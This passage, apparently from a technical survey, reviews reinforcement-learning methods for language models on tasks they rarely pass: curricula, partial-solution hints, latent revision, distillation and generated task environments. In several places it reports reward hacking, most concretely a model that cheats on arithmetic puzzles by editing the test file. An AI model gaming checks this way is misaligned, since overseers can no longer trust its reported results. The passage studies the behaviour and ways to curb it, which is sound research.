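On the two unhelpful sets, the model learned habits that work only on small graphs. With two branches, it learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With branches of length two, it learned to look up a connection in the list and never needed to backtrack. In both cases it learned to solve only the easy half of the training set. Degree-5-Path-5 requires the model to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another, which is also how to solve the larger graph. The 65% prover had trained only on Degree-5-Path-5.

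Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including tasks of every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which easier ones will teach the right habit. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain why this can work and when it won't. In a simplified version of their theory, a model completes a task of L steps with probability Δᴸ, where Δ is its chance of getting one step right. If Δ is 0.8, it completes a 5-step task 33% of the time, a 15-step task 3.5% of the time, and a 45-step task 0.004% of the time. Practice on the 5-step task might raise Δ to 0.95, which would raise these rates to 77%, 46% and 10%, so the 45-step task would start to produce passes. Without the 15-step task, the model would have to become much more reliable on the 5-step task before the 45-step task gave any signal, and by then it would learn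 little from further practice on the 5-step task.

The same pattern appears when a real language model learns multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply 4-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps, but when it trained on 5-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When Huang, Wen and colleagues mixed every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned the lengths one after another and made some progress even on the longest. When the mixture included only 3, 6 and 9 digits, it never solved a 9-digit problem.

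A team can also present the easy tasks first instead of mixing them in. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares the two approaches on logic puzzles. Training on puzzles about two or three people and then on puzzles about four or five gave an average accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 41.2% for random mixing and 31.0% before training. But on some tasks, a model that moves on to harder problems may lose the easier skills. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports that practice on the hardest Sudoku puzzles kept improving performance on the easier ones, but that this effect was much weaker on KodCode's programming problems, where the model needed to keep revisiting the easier levels.

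### When easy problems get in the way

Easy problems had the opposite effect in another experiment. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. Training on these hard problems alone raised the model's pass@1 on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. When they mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time, pass@1 on the hard ones reached only 8.2%. With about 1,000 easy problems instead of 256, it reached 2.2%. The easy problems sped up progress at first, but progress then levelled off.

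Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a term from earlier research on reinforcement learning. The easy problems produce passes from the beginning, so they supply most of the early updates. Those updates change the same parameters that the hard problems depend on, making the policy better at the problems it already solves but less likely to use the approaches that the hard ones require.

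Dilution may explain part of the drop. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, only about a fifth of the attempts go to hard ones, so the model practices each hard problem less in a given number of steps. But dilution alone should slow learning rather than make it level off early. The extra easy problems also mainly hurt reliability. Going from 256 easy problems to 1,000 cut pass@1 on the hard set by almost three-quarters, while pass@16 rose slightly, from 23.8% to 25.1%.

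Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar imbalance. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems mostly improved results on the easy ones. Training on hard problems alone was better at widening the range of problems the model could solve, but the model forgot easy ones if this training went on too long. They trace the imbalance to pretraining. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network that had rarely seen some digits in pretraining was slow to learn them by reinforcement learning, and it took longer when its pretraining was more uneven. If they are right, removing the easy problems from the mix removes only part of the bias towards them.

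Easy tasks were essential for star graphs and harmful for mathematics, and one difference between the two cases is the starting point. In *POPE*, the untrained model passed 0.57% of new attempts at the hard problems. A problem with that success rate would go unsolved in 128 attempts almost half the time. Eight attempts at each of 256 such problems should yield about 12 passes, which is enough for training on them alone to begin. Adding easy problems could then only interfere with training that already worked, whereas on Degree-10-Path-10 the model was making no progress without them.

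The tasks also differ in how similar their problems are. One search procedure solves a star graph of any size, while two competition problems may have almost nothing in common. Qu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a model on one hard problem and one easy problem at a time. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. An equally easy but closely related problem did far less harm and may have helped; the paper's text reports a slight gain in speed, but a figure caption reports a loss. In DELTA, too, easier puzzles helped only when they were closely related to the hard ones.

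The size of the gap in difficulty may also matter. Qu and colleagues mixed problems the model solved 30% of the time with ones it almost never solved, and the mixture may have lacked the intermediate difficulty levels that made multiplication learnable. These explanations are compatible, and they suggest adding easier tasks when the model never passes the hard task and the easier ones exercise the same skill. They also suggest that adding many unrelated easy tasks is risky when training on the hard tasks alone already makes progress.

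However, leaving out the easy problems also lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The model trained with 1,000 easy problems scored 61.9%, and the one trained only on hard problems scored 49.6%.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), makes the hard problem itself easier by putting the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and telling the model to continue from there. To choose how much to reveal, the researchers cut each solution at evenly spaced points and use the shortest beginning from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If no beginning works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

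Training then includes each hard problem equally often with and without the partial solution. The update applies only to the text the model writes itself, so the model never learns to imitate the human's sentences. The table shows results without a partial solution in the prompt. The HMMT competition problems weren't in the training set.

| Training set | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
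|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

POPE nearly removed the harm from easy problems while keeping their benefits. The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so part of its gain on them may be specific to those problems. The HMMT scores are a better test of general skill, and POPE's advantage there ranges from 0.9 to 6.8 points.

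Qu and colleagues tried to increase random exploration by rewarding unpredictable word choices, and by raising the upper limit on probability changes, as DAPO does. Neither method made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable than plain training did, and both made the model's choices increasingly random. Training directly for pass@k did worse than plain training, which fits the failure of best-of-N training on star graphs.

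Practice with a partial human solution can also help a model solve the problem without one. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that the partial solution takes the model to a point from which it can sometimes finish, and training makes it good at finishing from there. To solve the original problem, it then only has to reach such a point by itself. Reaching one is easier for reasoning models because they often go back over earlier steps. While continuing the human's solution, they restate and recheck the part they were given, so they practise on text much closer to what they would write alone.

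They tested this by forbidding the model to repeat or paraphrase any of the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with the partial solution and fewer without it, as the explanation predicts. For the cipher, a hint might be "split the string into groups of three". A model that restates this idea in its own program practices using it, while one that continues from the hint without restating it learns only the steps that come after.

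### Who writes a hint, and when it disappears

Other methods change the hint as training proceeds. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, in which the policy writes its own hints. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, which reveals a reference solution piece by piece. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the hints used for Baidu's model.

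| Method | Source of the hint | When the model gets it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Start of a human solution | In half of the prompts for hard problems | It stays until training ends |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Start of a reasoning trace | From the beginning of training | It shrinks on a schedule set by the initial pass rate |
| SAGE | The policy's own summary of a reference solution | After every attempt in a group fails | The policy fails whole groups less often |
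| RGPO | Start of a reference solution | After a pass through the data with no success on the problem | It loses one segment after each pass through the data with a success |

ERNIE 5.0's schedule has a weakness on exactly the tasks in question. The share of the reasoning trace in the prompt at training step t is:

initial share × exp(−γ × t × initial pass rate)

Here γ sets the overall speed at which hints shrink. The hint for a problem that the model initially passes half the time shrinks ten times as fast as the hint for one it passes 5% of the time. But if the initial pass rate is zero, the exponent is also zero, and the hint never shrinks. If the formula were applied literally, the model would keep getting the full hint for such a problem even after it had learned to solve it without one.

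SAGE and RGPO avoid this by basing hints on the model's current results. RGPO cuts the reference solution into segments of equal length. The model first attempts every problem without hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next round reveals one more segment, and if any attempt passes, the next round hides one. With four attempts per problem, a hint tends to shrink once the success rate exceeds about 16%, because at that rate at least one of the four attempts passes half the time.

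Phan and colleagues also prove when hints are worth their cost. Suppose the policy passes with probability p without a hint and s with one. If it makes K attempts without a hint and M with one, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ × (1 − s)ᴹ

Without a hint, the chance of at least one pass in K + M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ⁺ᴹ. The hint therefore helps exactly when s is greater than p. If a hint raised the success rate on the cipher from 0.005 to 0.2, using it in eight of 16 attempts would raise the chance of at least one pass from 8% to 84%.

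This condition only concerns finding a success, and some successes aren't worth learning from. Putting a complete solution in the prompt gives the highest possible s, but Phan and colleagues found that a model always given one learned to copy the answer in a few words. Its training reward rose quickly while its performance without hints stayed poor. A strong hint can also make a problem too easy to produce mixed groups, which Liao and colleagues show are most likely at a success rate of one half. *ADHint* (2025) reports a similar optimum, with the best results from revealing about 20% of the solution, which kept average rewards between 0.5 and 0.7.

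### Removing the hint from the update

Once a hinted attempt passes, the training program can reinforce it with or without the hint in the prompt. SAGE keeps the hint when it calculates the update, so the policy learns what to write given the problem and the hint. RGPO removes the hint and trains the policy to produce the successful attempt from the original problem alone. When Liao and colleagues removed the hint from SAGE's update, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%.

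The difference may come from what each method does with failures. SAGE's modified version applied GRPO's rewards and penalties to attempts that the policy would hardly ever have written without the hint. RGPO imitates only hinted attempts that score higher than every unhinted one, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the unhinted attempts separately. In a simulation with partly wrong reference solutions, RGPO solved 99.5% of the hard test problems, while plain GRPO solved none. Without the filter on hinted attempts, RGPO did about as badly as direct imitation of the references, which solved 12.8%. On average, only 7.4 hinted attempts per run passed the filter, but these were enough because the same hard decisions came up in many of the simulated problems, which may not happen in real tasks.

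On real mathematics problems, RGPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's average on four benchmarks to 26.8%, compared with 16.1% before training, 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best earlier hint method. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the score rose from GRPO's 12.2% to 22.1%. The gain was smallest on the 2024 AIME, the hardest benchmark for the model, where the score rose only from 4.3% to 5.1%.

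SAGE's gains over GRPO were smaller, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | SAGE | Problems with no pass in training, GRPO | Problems with no pass in training, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1% | 42.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.7% | 70.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The weakest model gained most, probably because it had the most unsolved problems. But even with hints, it never passed 30% of them. SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, because it tries up to three levels of hint whenever a group fails. A faster version, which sets the hint level from the previous round's results, took 1.2 times as long and kept between a sixth and two-thirds of the gain. All scores are from the best checkpoint of each run.

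Hints the policy wrote itself worked better than hints from a stronger model. A rival method that used hints from GPT-5.2 scored slightly below plain GRPO on all three models, and Liao and colleagues suspect that those hints revealed too much. In a separate test on problems Qwen3-4B had never solved, hints the policy kept rewriting during training worked better than hints it wrote once at the start, perhaps because the new ones suited its current ability. The policy needs a reference solution to summarize, so SAGE can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

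### Revising a failed attempt

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) needs only the correct final answer. It starts from a failed attempt and searches for a small change to the reasoning that would lead the same model to the right answer. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before processing it. LatentRevise adjusts the embeddings of the first 80% of the failed attempt in ten small steps, leaving the model itself unchanged. Each step makes the correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely, while keeping the text fluent.

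Unrestricted changes could encode the answer in the embeddings themselves, so each adjusted embedding must remain a blend of real tokens' embeddings. The model then writes a new ending. If the ending reaches the correct answer, the program converts the adjusted embeddings back to the nearest real tokens and adds the whole attempt to the group as a success. With the published settings, about two-thirds of each embedding still comes from the original token after ten steps, so the converted text is probably close to the failed reasoning, followed by an ending that corrects it. This fits the examples, whose new endings often contain phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider".

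About 40% of the problems that the model had never solved yielded at least one success this way. Guo, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 6,580 problems it had failed in all of 32 attempts, and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | – |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per problem | 14.7% | 44.8% | 5.8 hours |
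| GRPO, 16 attempts per problem | 17.7% | 50.7% | 9.6 hours |
| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 7.2 hours |

Plain GRPO made the model worse, while LatentRevise improved it and took less time than GRPO with twice as many attempts. LatentRevise's lead over GRPO with doubled attempts is less certain, because most of it comes from solving three more of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on never-solved problems raised pass@32 only from 64.4% to 65.1%. Training on the full set of easy and hard problems improved it more clearly, to 71.3%, compared with 68.8% for GRPO with doubled attempts.

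A search that aims at a known answer is especially likely to reach it through faulty steps, because the adjustments push the reasoning towards that answer whether or not the steps support it. The benchmark gains suggest that, at least in mathematics, enough of the revised attempts were sound for training on them to help. On multiple-choice questions, the same method could easily fill the training data with false explanations.

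## Model-written solutions and generated tasks as training data

Synthetic data can be finished solutions written by another model or new tasks with automatic checks. Training the policy to copy a solution can replace the reward, so the policy doesn't have to pass the task first. New tasks still require a reward, because the policy has to attempt each task and the check has to grade the attempt.

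### Copying a stronger model

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, it is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. It works at any success rate, because one correct program for the cipher is enough for an update.

When a policy nearly always fails a task, a solution also provides far more information than a pass/fail verdict, about 170 times as much for the cipher. Training the policy to imitate solutions can therefore get it started on tasks where pass/fail rewards never produce an update.

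Distillation needs a teacher that can do the task, and a developer training the strongest available model doesn't have one. Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes, so teams check solutions before training on them where they can. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), for example, keeps only the teachers' successful attempts. A check on the result can still pass solutions that cheat, and the student then learns to cheat, as happened in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

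Even perfect solutions show the student only how to continue from the teacher's own steps. If the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't make, it has no example of how to recover. A student that has a 1% chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step, and can't return, has only a 37% chance of still being on the path after 100 steps. This problem especially affects agents that use tools, because one unusual action can change what the tools return from then on.

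### Training on the policy's own successes

When there is no teacher model to supply solutions, a model can be trained on its own. In *rejection sampling*, the model attempts each task several times, a check discards the failed attempts, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version in which a reward model picks the best attempts, which suits tasks that have no such check.

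Developers often place this step between two rounds of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same sequence for a model meant to control agents in the physical world. After the first round, the policy attempts each question four times, and a language model rejects incoherent reasoning. The team then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining attempts. The team favours questions on which the attempts agree, to guard against lucky guesses, but this probably also favours questions the policy already finds easy.

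Rejection sampling closely resembles pass/fail reinforcement learning, but it gives passes a weight of 1 and failures 0, so it makes no negative updates. On a single task, with attempts sampled from the current policy, both methods change the policy in the same direction on average, because making passes more likely makes failures less likely.

Rejection sampling and GRPO weight tasks differently. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at each of two tasks and passes one task once and the other 15 times. Under GRPO, the positive advantages total 3.87 for each task. Rejection sampling produces one training example for the hard task and 15 for the easy one. Unless the team limits the number of examples per task, most of the dataset will come from tasks the policy already does well.

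Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the methods on mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Rejection sampling with GRPO's limit on probability changes | 56.1% | 27.6% |
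| Fixed advantages of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

With the same limit on probability changes, rejection sampling came within a point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but GRPO then overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied when training reinforces only answers that pass.

They traced the poor result for fixed advantages to groups in which every attempt fails, which GRPO ignores. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, found a large gain from the same advantages on GSM8K.

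Penalizing failed solutions matters more when a model has a useful skill that it seldom uses. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems with its thinking mode switched off. With that mode on, the model could already solve 94.5% of the MATH test problems. Training only on failures raised its accuracy without thinking mode to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, but training only on passes did not improve it. They argue that reinforcing passes strengthens whatever the model already does most often, while penalizing failures moves probability to other approaches it knows.

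If the policy never passes, rejection sampling produces no training data. STaR, an early relative of the method, works around this by giving the model the correct answer to a hard problem and asking for reasoning that leads to it. Like other searches that start from a known answer, this form of hinting risks producing false explanations.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can follow a changed rule. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on examples, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

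In one task, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model navigated city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions, and the test asked for directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Each prompt stated the current rule. The table gives results under the new rules, as the share of card puzzles solved and the share of correct navigation steps:

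| Task | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The model could probably still navigate after its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that keeps answering "north" when the prompt asks for "left" fails almost every step, even if it can find the route. The experiment shows that long training on examples of one narrow rule can instill a habit that overrides the instructions.

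When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on the card task, every reinforcement learning run failed because the model's rambling answers couldn't be graded. Starting from a heavily fine-tuned model didn't work either, because reinforcement learning couldn't undo the habit the model had learned in fine-tuning. The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback. Accuracy under the new card rule rose by 6.0 points when the model had up to ten tries at a puzzle, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

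*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for verdicts. It compares a team that has n correct solutions from an expert with a team that has n graded attempts by its own model. A model may write up to H tokens and earns 1 point for each token from the moment it reaches the answer, so the measure rewards speed as well as correctness.

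In the worst case, imitation falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple method that learns from graded attempts falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these amounts are 100 and 1, ignoring constants.

The result holds only if the model's correct solutions vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer and the model sometimes produces an attempt clearly better than its own average. The variation matters because a student trained to copy a mixture of direct and roundabout solutions doesn't learn which are better.

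Hard tasks are less likely to meet the second condition. The bound for graded attempts is inversely proportional to the probability of such an attempt, which Setlur and colleagues estimate at about a quarter of the success rate for the models they tested. For the cipher, that probability would be 0.00125, which makes the bound 800 times looser. The theory also assumes an expert that behaves much like the model, so it doesn't cover copying a much stronger teacher.

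The experiments on real mathematics problems, which used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, support the theory only indirectly. One method fine-tuned a model on examples in which several wrong solutions preceded a correct one. The other generated many solutions and used a trained judge to choose among them, which made it about eight times as efficient in tokens at test time and six times as efficient in training data.

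That second method uses search when answering instead of reinforcement learning, which would have taken too much compute at these lengths. The experiments used reinforcement learning only on a toy problem with the much older GPT-2 XL, where it beat imitation unless the example solutions were nearly uniform. Imitation also did better on the mathematics problems where solutions varied little. Imitation may therefore suit tasks with a standard procedure better than tasks that can be solved in many ways.

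Neither paper shows that distillation is generally worse. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that small models can learn to reason better from distillation than from reinforcement learning, and proposes filtering the examples to help the skill generalize better. DeepSeek's small models also did well after training on R1's outputs, which contain long and varied reasoning, unlike examples of a single card rule.

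### Scoring every token of the student's attempt

*On-policy distillation* addresses the student's unfamiliar mistakes by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it. At each token, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose the same token. The student's update depends on this number:

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the result is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. With respective probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the result is 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. The average of these numbers, with the sign reversed, is the *reverse KL divergence* between the two models, which training pushes toward zero.

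On the cipher task, a teacher that knows the solution would assign a low probability to the line in program B that swaps the letters of a short last group. The update would target that line and have little effect on the correct ones. This method needs only one attempt per task, even if that attempt fails, whereas GRPO typically needs eight or more, according to *Self-Distilled Reasoner*.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced the Qwen team's earlier finding that on-policy distillation matches reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The saving depends on having a suitable teacher, and training one, often with reinforcement learning, has its own cost.

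### Merging specialists

In 2026, several developers used on-policy distillation to combine specialist models they had trained separately with reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced this approach as *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. A single student model attempts tasks from several domains, and the specialist for each domain scores the student's tokens.

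*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training specialists with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then using this method in place of a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness and safety. Lambert also lists Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained with this method.

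These systems still use pass/fail rewards to train the specialists that the student later copies. Some developers then drop these rewards when training the student. *Motif 3* (2026) did so while distilling seven specialists, with one attempt per prompt. But training a student only to match its teachers does little to push it past them. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), MiMo-V2.5's training therefore adds an outcome reward to the teacher's scores.

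Simpler ways of merging specialists may work almost as well as the on-policy method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on recorded solutions matched that method, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites a similar finding for recorded solutions that pass a check, provided the specialists stay close to the student. The student then probably makes few mistakes that its teachers wouldn't, so scoring its own attempts adds less. But *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that averaging the specialists' parameters, or fine-tuning on one domain after another, often improves one skill at the expense of another.

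A stronger teacher model can produce a weaker student. *MOPD* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student. The researchers replaced its mathematics teacher, a specialist trained from the same starting model, with the larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The two benchmark scores that changed most fell from 51.5 to 45.6 and from 65.3 to 51.6. With another version of the training objective, which uses the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens, both scores fell below 1. The larger model would have written different solutions, so its probabilities were apparently a poor guide to how the student's solutions should continue. Prakash and Buvanesh suspected the same problem when capable provers failed to help a policy on path-finding puzzles.

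### Correct answers that resemble demonstrations

Demonstrations can also teach qualities that a pass/fail reward doesn't measure. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell demonstrations from the policy's attempts. The policy's reward is the pass/fail verdict multiplied by the discriminator's probability that the attempt is a demonstration. A failed attempt earns 0 however human it looks, and a correct attempt earns more if it resembles the demonstrations. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, so a habit that becomes too common in the policy's attempts starts to lower the reward.

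They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Fixing programs.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with pass/fail rewards alone. Pass/fail training taught the model to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while the combined reward kept its changes about as small as people's.
- **Writing stories.** Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 25,000 human stories, with a learned judge's preference in place of a check. Its win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone scored slightly higher, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.
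- **Arithmetic puzzles with a faulty check.** Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could pass by editing the test file. With the combined reward, its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated in about 1% of attempts. With pass/fail rewards after supervised fine-tuning, it cheated in more than 96%, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations for the arithmetic puzzles and cheated in 10% of them. The discriminator still discouraged cheating, probably because the policy began to cheat much more often than o4-mini had. But the discriminator can only discourage cheating that it can detect. It can easily detect an edited test file, but it may not be able to distinguish a subtly wrong program from a human-written one.

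Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations barely improved accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles and made the stories worse, because they became less coherent and got stuck in loops. The model learned to imitate the look of the examples more easily than their quality. But the combined reward, like a plain pass/fail reward, can't help with a task the policy never passes.

### Programs that generate tasks

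Generated tasks complement pass/fail rewards by supplying problems that the policy sometimes passes. A generator for the cipher could vary the string length and group size, and check any answer by encoding it again. Neither step requires a model that can solve the cipher, so generated tasks can be used without the stronger teacher that distillation needs.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 task generators covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. The team trained two small models on its mathematics tasks with GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on the MATH benchmark but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 points on GSM8K. Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than the margin of error, and it should be interpreted cautiously because a related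 Qwen model improved on part of that benchmark even with random rewards.

Skills also transferred between subjects within the library. Practice on algorithmic puzzles raised Qwen's accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Part of these gains may come from learning the answer format, which training also rewarded. But practice on algebra or games lowered accuracy on a set of abstract pattern puzzles by about 2 points.

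### Adjusting the difficulty

A fixed set of generated tasks eventually becomes too easy. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 generators with adjustable difficulty. Training starts at each generator's easiest level. The program adds the next level when the policy succeeds in at least 90% of attempts at the hardest current level, and drops the easiest level when the range becomes too wide. The hardest problems in use are therefore usually one level above what the policy has mastered.

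In a comparison on single tasks such as sorting a list, adjusting the difficulty during training kept the share of groups containing both passes and failures higher than fixed ranges did. With a narrow, easy range, the policy mastered every problem and that share fell to zero. With a wide range, most problems were too easy or too hard. But adjusting the difficulty can't help a policy that never passes the easiest level, so someone has to design a level that is easy enough.

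In the main test, Zeng and colleagues used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Another 1,100 hours with all 400 generators raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original training data for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points.

Generated tasks also helped a model that had previously learned only from supervised fine-tuning. Training OpenThinker3-1.5B on them gave results about 2 points better than training it on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems that cost about $138,000 to build. The researchers consider their generators much cheaper, though writing 400 of them by hand took a great deal of expert work.

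The variety of training problems mattered as well as their number. Four models trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 problem generators were tested on problems from 50 other generators. Models trained on more generators consistently did better, even though a single generator can produce an unlimited number of problems.

### Letting a model write the generators

Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models write generators but found it hard to maintain quality. Instructions could be ambiguous, generators unreliable, and checks unable to handle the variety of valid answers. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, automated the work by filtering heavily. Starting from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments for each, consisting of a generator and a check. Of these roughly 800, 418 survived the following filters:

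1. A model reads the code. The check must either work without a reference answer or use computation that would be hard to do by hand.
2. A model reads sample questions and looks for missing information and loopholes. An environment that fails either review gets one revision before the team discards it.
3. Claude attempts problems at five levels of difficulty. The team keeps an environment only if the success rate falls significantly as the level rises.

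The last filter removes tasks that Claude always solves and tasks that it never solves at any difficulty level. Like the filter Chen and colleagues used for Codex, it can't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one. But it can keep a task that Claude solves at the easy levels and never at the hardest, so problems beyond Claude's ability can still enter the training set. A task whose check is only occasionally wrong could also pass all three filters.

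He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments. They also tested two alternatives that reward a match with a reference answer. In one, Claude wrote and ran a program to get that answer, and in the other, it worked the answer out in words. They measured accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and its more difficult successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard:

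| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Model-written check | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Answer from a model-written program | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Answer worked out in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |

On the easier benchmark, answers worked out in words gave less than a third of the gain, presumably because more of them were wrong. Answers from programs did almost as well as checks, which the researchers had expected to do best because checking can be easier than solving. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from running code. On the harder benchmark, all three sources gave practically the same result. A model that always gives the most common answer would score 13.1% there.

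The gains on BIG-Bench Hard also overstate the improvement in reasoning. When the prompt included three worked examples, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, so the difference shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8. Some of the keywords came from that benchmark's own tasks, which may have biased the training towards it. The gains on mathematics are less open to this objection because none of the environments came from the benchmarks used to measure them. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME.

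## Whether pass/fail training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Pass/fail training may only increase how often a model produces solutions it already finds occasionally, rather than teach it to do something new. That would still be valuable on the cipher, where it could raise the success rate from 0.005 to 0.9. But it would not help with a task the model never solves. A team would then need another source of solutions, such as a stronger model.

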